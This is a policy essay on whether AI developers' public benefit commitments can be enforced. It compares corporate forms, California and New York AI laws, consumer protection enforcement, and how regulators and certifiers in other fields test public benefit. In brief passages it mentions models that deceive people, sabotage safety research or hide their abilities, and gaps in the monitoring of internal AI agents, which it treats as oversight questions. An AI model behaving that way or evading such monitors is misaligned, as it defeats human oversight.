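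Few AI startups are nonprofits or benefit corporations. The Information found only 4 among the 96 American startups in its database of generative AI companies. The true number may be lower, because the article treats xAI as a benefit corporation and it may not be one. Andrew Harper, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told the publication that these structures "create friction for investors". A rule that applied only to companies with a public purpose would have missed at least 92 of the 96. That count understates the rule's reach, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic, which it would cover, are far larger than nearly all of the others.

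### Reasons to keep the promise

Harper's explanation is hard to reconcile with the fundraising data. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026) studied all Delaware PBCs and found that they raise venture capital at twice the rate of traditional corporations, partly because some investors want social as well as financial returns. Investment in PBCs rises when venture capitalists raise social-impact funds, and falls after states adopt policies against environmental and social investing that restrict the funds' own investors.

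The doubling does not mean that a typical startup would raise twice as much by converting, because founders who choose the form may already have sympathetic investors in mind. Impact funds also cannot supply the sums that a leading AI developer needs. Altman seems to have accepted this in May 2025, when he told reporters that a "fully normal company" might find fundraising easier but that OpenAI's mission was a reason not to become one. He also had a practical reason to keep the mission, because two attorneys general were examining his plans at the time.

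Protection from takeovers appeals even to founders who care little about the public. Since the *Drakes Landing* ruling, a PBC's board need not sell to the highest bidder. Had Twitter been a PBC, its directors could probably have refused Musk's offer.

Recruitment and trust are harder to measure. Few people can build the most advanced models, and those who can often have a choice of employers. A charter gives recruiters something firmer to show them than a slogan, and it may reassure governments and business customers too. Anthropic has added costlier promises to its charter, pledging at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund and 80 percent of the founders' personal wealth to charity, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. A company that has promoted itself this way would look foolish if it dropped its public purpose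 when a state asked for proof.

New burdens would probably lead the developers that care least about their missions to drop their public benefit commitments. Supporters of certification might not mind, since a promise that a company would delete to avoid an audit was never worth much, but the public would also lose any oversight rights that came with the promise, at the companies that most need watching.

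### Whether the form changes behaviour

A company's ability to leave a legal form matters less if the form has little effect while the company keeps it. In a November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque examined whether form affects conduct at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison was possible because the three have different legal forms and OpenAI has changed its own. The report describes their business structures, then examines each company's practices, and finally considers how to enforce their missions.

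All three companies put their financial interests first when interests conflict. The summary that announced the report (Lévesque 2026, in *Coming Soon*) adds that structures meant to balance commerce with wider responsibilities cannot withstand financial pressure, and that selling shares to the public makes this worse.

Comparing three companies can disprove the claim that a PBC charter guarantees the mission comes first, because one clear case of a PBC choosing money over its mission would be enough, but it cannot measure how much a charter matters. Google is more than twenty years older than Anthropic and can pay for AI out of its advertising profits, so any difference between them might have nothing to do with their charters. OpenAI changed its form as its need for money grew, so its earlier and later conduct differ for at least two reasons. Ideally, Anthropic would be compared with a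 company that had the same founders and investors but an ordinary charter, and no such company exists.

Outsiders are also more likely to see a company put sales ahead of its mission than the reverse. Putting sales first usually involves a public release, but a company may never mention that it held a model back for the sake of its mission.

A February study by the Center for Democracy and Technology (2026) helps a little by adding Meta and xAI to Lévesque's three developers. It examines how market strategy and corporate structure shape decisions at all five. xAI is a useful addition because it changed its form without changing its owner, though fourteen months is a short period over which to judge a startup.

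Other writers put more weight on structure. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026) argues that a generative AI company's form affects its ability to serve the public good. But its main example is a failing form, the hybrid of for-profit incentives and nonprofit oversight. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) suggests only that structure may affect how companies balance profit, safety and national security.

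Lévesque's finding could also support either of two opposite conclusions, that states should ignore missions or that they should start enforcing them. For most of their history, none of the three companies had an outside body judging whether it delivered a benefit, so Lévesque's comparison covered only promises that insiders enforce, and found them weak. Lévesque does not give up on missions, and ends with ways civil society can hold the companies to their word. The announcement mentions shareholder activism and the stricter accountability that securities law imposes on listed companies.

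Securities law governs what a company tells investors. If Anthropic told them that it delayed risky models and its internal records showed otherwise, shareholders who lost money when the truth came out could sue for fraud. They would not need the $2 million of stock required to sue over how directors balance profit against public benefit. The same law covers Alphabet, which has no mission in its charter.

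This remedy compensates investors for losses, so they might have nothing to claim if a company broke its mission and made more money as a result. Activists face a different obstacle at Anthropic, where the founders have enough votes to defeat most proposals they oppose. OpenAI is not yet listed, although it filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026.

### Rules that apply to every large developer

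California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is the main example of a rule that applies regardless of corporate form. Large developers must publish and follow safety frameworks that explain how they will prevent catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Companies may not make misleading statements about their compliance.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, describes the first public dispute over the law, which came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was its first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this level required special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI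 did not appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model lacked that ability. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It acknowledged that it had no definitive test of this ability and relied on substitute measures. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

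This dispute resembles the problem with PBC boards, because the company wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged its own results. But here an attorney general can challenge the company's reading in court and seek penalties that could run into millions of dollars. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and communicate honestly about it.

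New York's RAISE Act, which also concerns the transparency of frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she said it would require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general announced a unit of lawyers to enforce this and other technology laws. The unit seems to be the first state enforcement team devoted to AI, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The office was still hiring for it in late November.

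A company that gives up the benefit form must still follow rules of this kind. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train generative AI systems available to Californians. xAI is challenging the law. A district judge refused to suspend it, and xAI's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in July 2026, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). The case is partly about free speech, so rules that compel disclosure carry legal risks of their own.

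| Source of oversight | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet | xAI, now part of SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity law | Yes | No | No | No |
| Directors' duty to balance a public benefit | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consumer protection law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure rules for listed companies | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Yes |

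### A mission as a promise to customers

Consumer protection law is the oldest of these tools and the one officials have used most against AI companies. Broadly, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choice. A company that advertises its public mission is making statements to customers, so in principle an official can test whether they are deceptive.

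Most mission statements would pass the test because they are so vague. Courts assume no sensible customer relies on general boasting, and "benefits all of humanity" is close to that. More specific claims are riskier, such as Amodei's pledge that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident in its systems' safety. If the company later released a model that its own safety staff had told him they did not trust, an attorney general could plausibly argue that the pledge was a false promise. California's lawsuit against OpenAI similarly challenges what the company told the public about its safeguards, not its charter.

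Federal officials are looking at similar questions. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. The agency was reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that the company had warned of significant costs and possible changes to how it designs its models. The agency is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it needed no new AI law.

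State officials acted earlier, in June 2026, when a coalition of 42 state attorneys general opened an investigation of OpenAI days after it filed for its share sale. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that New York's subpoena covered advertising, user engagement, health data, the treatment of minors and seniors, and internal policies. OpenAI said it was cooperating. Consumer law allowed many more officials to act than a year before, when only California and Delaware had been able to bargain over the company's charitable purpose. States have also generally relied on consumer law in their lawsuits over harmful chatbot conversations, according to Legal 500.

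These laws can still reward companies that promise less. Under consumer law, a developer cannot break safety claims it never made. SB 53 requires a framework but lets the developer write it, so a loosely worded one carries less legal risk. A rule avoids this incentive only if the state writes the standard itself, for instance by naming the tests that every model above a certain level of ability must pass.

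### What a floor leaves out

Defenders of certification reply that conduct rules set minimum standards to prevent harm, which a company can meet without doing any good. Suppose the developer that promised free medical software to 500 rural clinics cancels the project to save money. The cancellation causes no catastrophe and breaches no safety framework. The clinics paid nothing, so a claim that the developer cheated them as customers would be weak. The developer could therefore break its promise and still comply with every conduct rule in the table.

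Conduct rules also leave directors free to weigh whatever they like. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls the rule that OpenAI's directors consider only the mission in safety decisions the most important concession in the 2025 agreements. SB 53 has no such rule. A developer choosing between three months of tests and $5 billion in sales may give the sales full weight, provided it follows its safety framework. Legislators could narrow the gap by regulating how all AI companies govern themselves. In a law journal article comparing OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Fan and Nguyen propose requiring AI startups to create a board safety committee. This would give every AI startup something like OpenAI's committee, though perhaps without its power to halt a release.

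Treating companies differently because of their promises can also be fair. OpenAI built its business with charitable assets, which the public had a stake in before any investor did. PBCs received no such assets, but the legal form gives their directors the freedom to turn down a high bid and their founders a credential that appeals to some investors and recruits. Companies choose to take these advantages, and a state can ask for evidence as a condition.

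Rules on conduct and rules tied to a company's form can also work together, as they already do at OpenAI, which California is suing under general law while the 2025 memorandum remains in force. If safety duties bind every large developer, a company can't escape them by giving up the PBC form. It would save only the cost of proving its benefit, so a state that wanted companies to keep their promises would have to hold that cost down.

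## How regulators and private certifiers test public benefit in other fields

In the year to March 2025, one small office in Britain oversaw 37,081 community interest companies, which exist to benefit a community. It spent £380,212, or about £10 per company, according to the CIC Regulator's *Regulator of Community Interest Companies Annual Report 2024 to 2025* (2025). The money pays for judging each company's purpose when it registers, and for very little after that.

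Certification would require more, but several governments and one private certifier already do parts of it. American hospitals have reported for decades on the benefit they provide in return for a tax exemption.

### Britain's community interest test

A community interest company (CIC) trades like any other limited company, but an "asset lock" keeps its property in community use. Under the *Companies (Audit, Investigations and Community Enterprise) Act 2004*, it can register only if "a reasonable person might consider" that its activities are for the benefit of the community. The word "might" makes this a low bar, because the Regulator can approve a company without believing it will do good, as long as a reasonable person could think so.

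The CIC Regulator's *Information Pack* (2026) explains that the office applies the test by considering a company's purposes, its range of activities and who will benefit. The community can be a town, people with a particular disease or the whole population, but not "regular drinkers of ABC beer". A company that sells an ordinary product can pass because its profits go to a good cause. The Regulator may also fail a useful activity if a reasonable person would think it harms part of the community.

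The missions of OpenAI and Anthropic would probably pass the community interest test on their wording alone. Their political activity might be a bigger obstacle, since a company that campaigns politically cannot be a community interest company (CIC). According to the pack, this rule is meant to keep the Regulator out of political debates. Whether humanity gains more from faster or slower AI development is close to being such a debate. British legislators limited the Regulator's discretion by excluding these questions, which would not work for a commission set up to answer them.

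An applicant's main evidence is a statement, signed by every director, of how its activities will benefit the community. After that it files a yearly report on the CIC Regulator's form, *CIC 34 Community Interest Company Report*, describing what it did, how this benefited the community, and how it consulted the people its work affects. Attaching a social audit is optional.

The annual report on the sector includes four case studies that show the kind of evidence companies produce. Mental Health Swims, which runs group swims for people with mental health problems, surveyed more than 500 participants, and 75 percent said their mental health had improved. This result is encouraging, but people who disliked the swims had probably stopped coming, and some of the others might have recovered anyway. Market Harborough Fixers, a repair group, records 4,688 kg of waste prevented, and its case study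 also says that it "probably saw lots of people" with broken belongings last year. Nobody expects a volunteer repair group to run a controlled trial, but an AI developer worth a trillion dollars could reasonably be asked for stronger evidence.

Few people regulate community interest companies (CICs). *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog* (Preston, 2026) reports that the Regulator does the job alongside being chief executive of Companies House, the UK's company registry, with the help of nine colleagues. They approved 8,376 new CICs in 2024–25, or more than 30 every working day. The *Information Pack* says that the office does not proactively supervise individual companies, and it warns readers not to assume that filing a report will alert the Regulator to a problem.

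The best figure on refusals dates from 2016–17, when the CIC Regulator rejected 30 percent of the 4,007 applications it received, or about 1,200, according to its *Want to register a community interest company* (2017). The regulator blamed avoidable mistakes, most of them on the standard company registration form. Because applications can fail over a missing signature or a wrong address, the rejection rate is a poor guide to how many applicants would have provided no public benefit.

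Removals for failing the test seem to be rarer still. In 2024–25 the Regulator received 36 complaints and opened no formal investigations. That year 3,832 CICs dissolved, but companies close for many reasons. Preston found that earlier annual reports also recorded no investigations, and the one for 2022–23 described this as "a fantastic achievement". He suspects that complaints are few because the public has not heard of the office. The Fundraising Regulator, which handles only complaints about fundraising, received 73 about CICs in the year to August 2025, about twice as many.

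Serious cases sometimes reach a court by another route. The CIC Regulator passes them to the Insolvency Service, which investigates companies, and one CIC ended up in the High Court, according to the Regulator's undated *Information release 10 Complaints about CICs*. The government plans to merge the Regulator into Companies House, as a minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Companies House* (2025).

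This light regime can reasonably be defended for CICs. They do not get charities' tax reliefs, most are tiny, and the asset lock protects the public's interest in their property even if nobody reads the reports. None of these reasons would apply well to a large AI developer that pays its shareholders without restriction.

### A stricter regulator, and a limit on what it may judge

The Charity Commission, which registers charities in England and Wales, has far more money. Preston puts its annual budget at £37.9 million, and its *Casework and registrations data* (2026) counts 171,112 charities, so it has roughly £220 per charity. Its test is also stricter. All of a charity's purposes must fall within categories that the law recognises as charitable and be for the public benefit. Trustees must report every year on how they have pursued those purposes.

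In the year to March 2026 the Commission received 11,759 applications and registered 4,650 charities. These figures do not give a refusal rate because, as Stone King's *Charity Commission caseload issues continue* (2026) points out, outsiders cannot tell how many of the other applications were refused, how many were withdrawn and how many were still waiting.

The Charity Commission can open a statutory inquiry into a registered charity and has powers to protect its assets. Late paperwork often attracts the Commission's attention. Its *Investigation launched into anti-poverty charity after failure to comply with official orders* concerns a charity in Essex that had not filed proper accounts. The inquiry, which opened in January 2026 and has reached no conclusions, will examine the accounts and how far the charity carries out its purposes for the public benefit. A missing report can therefore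 lead to scrutiny of a charity's public benefit, which rarely happens to a CIC.

The Commission once tried to judge how much benefit was enough. In 2009 it assessed five fee-charging private schools and found that two did not do enough for people who could not afford the fees. The schools' association challenged its guidance, and in 2011 a tribunal ruled that a school must offer poorer people more than a token benefit, but that trustees decide what is appropriate beyond that. The Commission had to withdraw part of its guidance. The tribunal left most of the decision to trustees even though the Commission had expert staff, a statutory role and a much narrower question to judge than benefit to humanity.

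### Auditors in France and a consumer watchdog in Italy

France comes closest to independently checking whether companies deliver their stated benefit. Under a 2019 law, a company can become a mission-led company (*société à mission*) by writing a purpose and one or more social and environmental objectives into its articles of association. A committee that includes at least one employee monitors the mission and reports every year. An accredited independent third party must verify at least every two years whether the company is meeting its objectives. This body can examine documents and visit sites, and the company must publish the resulting opinion on its website. More than a thousand companies have adopted the status, including the food group Danone in 2020.

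If the auditor finds that the company has missed an objective, a public prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to make the company stop describing itself as mission-led. The company pays no fine for missing the objective and can continue operating. Losing the label might hurt a firm a good deal if its customers or recruits care about it, but other firms would have to do little more than remove it from their documents.

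The French audit examines results, but only against objectives the company wrote. A developer that promised to "support" rural medicine would pass more easily than one that promised to connect 500 clinics by a fixed date. The law therefore gives companies a mild incentive to write vague objectives, though an auditor may decline to reach a conclusion if an objective is too vague to check.

Italy, which has had benefit companies (*società benefit*) since 2016, relies on consumer protection instead. Each company assesses its own impact every year using a standard developed by an outside body, attaches the report to its accounts and publishes it online. The competition authority, which also handles misleading advertising, can act against a company that fails to pursue its stated benefit. Because the statute applies the consumer rules directly to such a company, the authority has less need to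 show that a vague mission misled customers.

Fines can reach millions of euros, a heavier sanction than France's. But the same statute requires the authority to do the work within its existing resources. The authority also polices cartels and false advertising across the whole economy, so it has little reason to spend time checking whether a small winery did enough for its village.

### Minnesota's missing reports

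Most American states with a benefit corporation law require a report and leave it to the company to produce one. In Delaware, the report goes only to stockholders. Minnesota requires its public benefit corporations to file an annual report with the secretary of state, who must revoke the status of a company that misses the deadline. A company that acts quickly can pay a fee to regain its status.

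This reporting rule is cheap to administer and hard to dispute because a clerk can see whether a report has arrived without making a judgement. The clerk does not check whether the report is true, so a company can keep its status indefinitely by filing a short, favourable report every March.

Still, automatic revocation addresses a real problem. In 2015, the law professor J. Haskell Murray looked for the reports of early benefit corporations in several states and found that fewer than one in ten had published what the law required. Most were small businesses whose owners may not have known about the duty, and compliance may have improved since. Under Minnesota's rule, a state would at least know which companies had not reported. But those companies would stop being benefit corporations and owe no further reports, so the state would lose its hold on them. A developer that regretted its promise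 could give up benefit corporation status simply by not reporting, although OpenAI Group would still be bound by its restructuring agreements.

### Third-party standards and B Lab

The Corporations Code defines the "third-party standard" for California's benefit corporations mostly by who wrote it. The author must be independent of the company, have relevant expertise, consult different interests and allow at least 30 days for public comment. The criteria and their weights must be public.

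These conditions are sensible, but they apply only to the standard. The company chooses which qualifying standard to use and assesses its own performance against it, and the statute says that no outsider needs to audit the assessment. Readers can at least compare one year's assessment with the next, since the company must apply the standard consistently or explain why it has not.

For most of its history, B Lab, the nonprofit that certifies B Corps, scored companies out of 200 points on a long questionnaire about their governance, workers, community, environment and customers. Its analysts checked a sample of the answers against documents, and a company needed 80 verified points to qualify. B Lab has said that the median score for ordinary businesses that complete the questionnaire is about 51. Certified companies repeated the process every three years.

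Because the points were added together, strength in one area could make up for weakness in another. A developer might have earned many points for generous parental leave, charitable giving and efficient buildings while releasing models its own safety staff distrusted. Many critics inside and outside the B Corp movement made the same complaint about large consumer brands.

In April 2025 B Lab published new standards that drop the total score. Companies must now meet minimum requirements in each of seven areas:

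- purpose and stakeholder governance
- climate action
- human rights
- fair work
- environmental stewardship
- justice, equity, diversity and inclusion
- government affairs and collective action

The certificate lasts five years, with a check part of the way through. This closes the offsetting loophole, and the government affairs area covers lobbying. Many of the requirements still concern having a policy, a plan or a published target, which is easier to audit and to achieve than effects on people.

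B Lab can also withdraw a certificate. In 2024 it did so for four agencies of the advertising group Havas, after campaigners complained that Havas had taken on work for the oil company Shell. The agencies had passed B Lab's points-based assessment, which did not capture the Shell work. A certifier of AI developers would probably also depend on outside complaints, and would need a process for hearing them.

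The main weakness of private certification is that nobody has to have it. Etsy gave up its own and carried on trading as before.

### States that license the certifiers

A state that doubts its own expertise can choose others to do the checking. California adopted a version of this for AI when the governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, after the Assembly had passed it by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The law concerns safety and compliance and does not cover whether a developer benefits the public, but its history is a good guide to what happens when a state tries to set up certifiers.

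The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had a defence against claims for injury or property damage, except where they had acted intentionally. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's sceptical analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, thought only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the expertise to qualify. Each certifier would have audited its own independence from the industry, and the attorney general could have accepted or rejected a certifier's plan but not changed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and the state's consumer lawyers, who seldom agree, both opposed the bill.

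CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the later versions, in which legislators removed one feature after another. First they weakened the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. Then they dropped the presumption, and later the proposed state commission on AI standards. They also changed what an audit covers. In one version, an auditor would have assessed whether an AI system "meets minimum safety, efficacy, reliability, or security requirements" in state law. In the final one, the auditor assesses the company's internal controls and processes for compliance rather than the system's behaviour, although good auditors will presumably want to look at both.

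The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating auditors, which the law calls "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider the auditors' expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess, and set up a procedure for suspending or removing them. The first designations could therefore be more than a year away, and there are no figures yet on refusals.

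The law has little force. No developer has to hire a designated auditor. In a lawsuit over harm, having been audited is relevant but not decisive. The agency must state on its website that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, so a company could not truthfully advertise an audit as the state's approval. Each auditor must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and governance, but does not have to disclose which companies passed.

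An auditor may also take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. That rule prevents the crudest form of bias, but the company can still choose a more lenient auditor the following year, so an auditor that wants to keep its clients has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has the same problem, though the law at least requires listed companies to be audited.

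The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced in the 2025–2026 session, is more demanding. The attorney general would license verifiers for specific risks. Applicants would have to define an acceptable level of each risk and name measurable outcomes, with baselines, targets, data sources and methods of measurement. If a system caused serious harm of the kind its verification was supposed to prevent, the attorney general would have to revoke the verifier's licence, unless the public interest justified a chance to correct the problem. Verification would be voluntary, but verified developers would gain a presumption against liability, which California had removed.

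Ohio bills lapse if they have not passed by the end of the session on 31 December 2026. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) only order a legislative commission to study whether a framework for such verifiers is feasible, and the commission's report was due by 1 November 2026, according to Williams Mullen (2026).

Ohio's requirement of baselines and targets would suit a benefit certificate well, because a benefit certifier, like a risk verifier, needs to know the starting conditions, what the company promised to change and where the figures come from. Ohio's verifiers would also have to report on the societal benefits they observe, but only in aggregate and with no target to meet.

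### What hospitals count as community benefit

Most American nonprofit hospitals pay no federal income tax. Since 1969 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has expected them to benefit their communities in return, but it sets no minimum amount. They report this spending on a schedule attached to their annual tax return, under headings such as free care for poor patients, medical training, research and programmes to improve local health.

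One of the largest headings is the Medicaid shortfall. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, often pays hospitals less than a treatment costs, and a hospital can count the difference as community benefit. An invented pair of hospitals shows what is odd about this. Each treats 1,000 Medicaid patients, for whom the programme pays $10,000 a head:

| | Cost per patient | Medicaid pays | Reported community benefit |
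|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient hospital | $11,000 | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Wasteful hospital | $14,000 | $10,000 | $4 million |

The two hospitals give patients the same care, but the wasteful one reports four times the benefit. Some of the shortfall is a real sacrifice, since a hospital could try to avoid Medicaid patients. However, the reported benefit measures the hospital's costs and doesn't show whether anyone's health improved.

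In a 2013 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Gary Young and colleagues examined the 2009 tax returns of more than 1,800 hospitals. The hospitals spent an average of 7.5 percent of their operating costs on community benefits. Over 85 percent of that went to free or underpaid patient care, and only around 5 percent went directly to improving the health of the wider community.

Ge Bai and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2021 that nonprofit hospitals spent $2.30 of every $100 of their costs on charity care in 2018, while for-profit hospitals, which have no tax exemption to justify, spent $3.80. On this measure, nonprofit hospitals did not help poor patients more than for-profit ones did, despite their public purpose, tax exemption and detailed yearly reports. Charity care is only one kind of benefit, however, and the two types of hospital may serve different areas. A similar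 comparison is hard to make for AI developers, whereas hospitals number in the thousands and come in several legal forms.

Correct calculations can give opposite results on whether nonprofit hospitals give back as much as they receive in tax breaks, depending on what is counted. The Lown Institute, a health policy think tank, leaves out the Medicaid shortfall, research and training, and concluded in 2024 that about 80 percent of nonprofit hospitals gave back less than their tax breaks were worth. The hospitals' trade association includes those items and finds that its members give back several times the value of their tax breaks.

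Enforcement has also been weak. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 30 hospitals that had reported no community benefit spending in 2016. The IRS could not show that it had examined any hospital over the issue, because it had no code for tracking such reviews. Officials also have little reason to start a case when they have no minimum to enforce.

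An AI developer that reported the computing cost of its free service as a public benefit would be using the same method as the hospitals, and it would look more generous if its models were less efficient.

### Purpose, process and results

The systems differ most in what a checker looks at before giving an answer:

| System | Main evidence | Who checks | Sanction | What the test examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
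| British CICs | Directors' statement, yearly report | Regulator, mostly at registration | Enforcement powers, rarely used | Purpose |
| Charities in England and Wales | Purposes, accounts, trustees' report | Charity Commission | Inquiry and protective powers | Purpose, and conduct if an inquiry opens |
| French mission-led companies | Documents and site visits | Accredited auditor | Loss of the label | Results, against the company's own objectives |
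| Italian benefit companies | Self-assessment against an outside standard | Competition authority | Consumer law fines | Pursuit of the stated purpose |
| Minnesota | Filed report | Secretary of state | Loss of status | Process |
| California benefit corporations | Self-assessment against an outside standard | No official | Lawsuit by insiders | Process |
| B Lab | Questionnaire and documents | Private certifier | Loss of the certificate | Mostly process |
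| SB 813 | Internal controls | Designated private auditor, if hired | None for the developer | Process |
| US nonprofit hospitals | Itemised spending | IRS | Loss of tax exemption | Spending |

Tests of purpose take little effort, but they come too early to show whether a company has delivered anything. Tests of process can identify a company that has stopped trying, or at least stopped filing reports. They suit an official who should not decide what is good for humanity, but a developer could pass all of them in a year when it helped nobody.

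Of the countries covered here, only France requires an outsider to check regularly whether a company has done what it promised. Even there, a developer whose objective was to reach 500 clinics could pass without improving any patient's health. A more meaningful certificate would need an objective about patients' health and someone other than the company with the power to require it. Ramarao's failed initiative would have given a public board that power. The Ohio bill would make verifiers set measurable outcomes, but only for harms.

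## What a benefit plan for an AI developer would contain and how delivery could be checked

Nobody can prove whether OpenAI has benefited all of humanity, because that goal does not specify who should be better off, by when, or by what measure. Lévesque quotes a similar promise from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to build AI "responsibly to benefit humanity". Anthropic's charter adds "long-term", which makes checking even harder because the company can describe any disappointing year as a step towards a later benefit.

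A benefit plan would have to replace these phrases with claims that could turn out to be false. OpenAI's nonprofit has made both vague and checkable promises. In October 2025 the Foundation committed $25 billion to health and related causes without a time frame, and in March 2026 it pledged to give out $1 billion over the next year, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). An accountant will be able to check the second promise in the spring of 2027 by adding up the grants, but no one can show that the first has been broken, because the Foundation can always say that the money is still to come. The $1 billion would be about 130 times the $7.6 million that the nonprofit gave out in 2024.

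Keeping the $1 billion pledge would show only that the money had been paid out. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that people tend to ask whether OpenAI's wealth is going to a charitable cause, but that it is equally important to ask whether its product serves humanity. He does not think tax forms can show that. Many more people use ChatGPT than will ever receive a grant, so a plan that covered only the Foundation's giving would leave out most of OpenAI's effect on the world.

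### Claims that can fail

A claim that a regulator could check has six parts: a beneficiary, a baseline, an indicator, a source of evidence, a checker and a consequence. The invented developer that promised free medical software to 500 rural clinics could write its promise in two ways:

| Part | Wording that cannot fail | Wording that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | Rural communities | Adults with high blood pressure at 500 named clinics |
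| Baseline | None | 48 percent of them have it under control today |
| Indicator | Clinics reached | Share under control after two years, at least 6 points higher than at similar clinics without the software |
| Source of evidence | The company's usage logs | The clinics' medical records, with names removed |
| Checker | The company | A university team that the regulator picks |
| Consequence | None | The company publishes the miss and funds the service for two more years; a second miss costs it the certificate |

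Suppose the developer installs the software at 250 clinics chosen by lottery and makes the other 250 wait two years. By then, the share of patients with their blood pressure under control has risen from 48 to 57 percent at the first group of clinics. It has also risen to 53 percent at the clinics still waiting, perhaps because a cheap new drug came onto the market. The software therefore accounts for 4 of the 9 points, and the company has missed its target of 6. If the first group of clinics treats 100,000 such patients, about 4,000 more of them have their blood pressure under control because of the software. Chance could also move the result by about a point, so the plan should state in advance what margin of error the checker will accept.

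The same six parts can describe a promise about a product. The first of the five principles in the public policy agenda OpenAI (2026) published in June is "democratization". A developer that took the word to mean wide access could promise that free users will always have a model at least as good as the one paying customers had nine months earlier. Release records would show whether it had kept the promise, and free users who remembered the earlier paid model could also check.

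### Four measurement problems

A well-written claim can still produce a true figure that misleads, most often because some of the benefit would have happened anyway. The lottery solves this for the clinics, but nobody can use a lottery to give a new model to only half the world. Suppose a developer's model finds a promising antibiotic, and a rival's model, released six weeks later, could have found it too. The developer can fairly claim only to have brought the discovery forward by six weeks. A checker could estimate this head start by giving competing models the same task as they are released. When several companies are only months apart, this test will reduce many claims.

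Harms can cancel out a benefit. WTOP reports that some of the OpenAI Foundation's grants will go towards reducing AI's effects on jobs and on mental health, especially children's. This seems a good use of the money, but if ChatGPT contributes to those problems, a plan that counted the grants and left out the damage would give OpenAI credit for reducing harm it helped cause. Subtracting the harms from the benefits does not fully solve the problem, because they may fall on different people. If a companion chatbot cheers up 95 of every 100 users a little and makes the other five seriously ill, the average can look fine. A plan should therefore list the harms the company expects, with their own indicators, and the checker should report them separately from the benefits.

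Some effects appear only after years. OpenAI acknowledges in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* that current research shows promising signs about students' performance but misses how AI affects learning over time. A pupil who uses a chatbot might hand in better homework this term and do worse in an exam two years later, after a regulator had certified the first year's results. OpenAI has developed a standard framework for studies that follow students over time. Susanna Loeb, who directs an education research initiative at Stanford, wants to understand effects on curiosity, creativity and confidence as well as on academic learning. A regulator could make its first finding provisional, then use studies of this kind to confirm or withdraw it. The company would have to keep paying for the follow-up studies until then, even if it had dropped its stated public benefit.

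The last problem is that a company can meet an indicator without serving its purpose, which economists call Goodhart's law. For example, outside researchers estimated that only 75 to 94 percent of the activity of OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. A regulator could track this figure from year to year, which makes it more useful than a general assurance that the company monitors its agents. But if a certificate depended on it, a company could reach 100 percent with a monitor that looked at everything and caught almost nothing. The checker would need a second test, such as planting known bad behaviour and counting how much of it the monitor finds.

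### Free access worth $200 million, or $12 million

AI developers are likely to put free access near the top of any benefit plan. TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI's growth raises questions about charitable compliance* reports that when OpenAI was worth $157 billion, its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the best way to accomplish its mission was to develop products that help people solve problems, including many that it offers for free. The value of free access depends heavily on how it is counted.

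Suppose a developer gives one million people a year's free access. The list price is $200 a year, so the company claims a public benefit of $200 million. Most of these people would never have paid, so the company has given up only the marginal cost of serving them (extra computing and support), which is $30 each, or $30 million in total.

Even without a benefit plan, the company would also have given away 60 percent of the accounts in the hope that some users would later subscribe. That leaves 400,000 people who have access only because of the plan. Serving them costs $12 million, 6 percent of the original claim.

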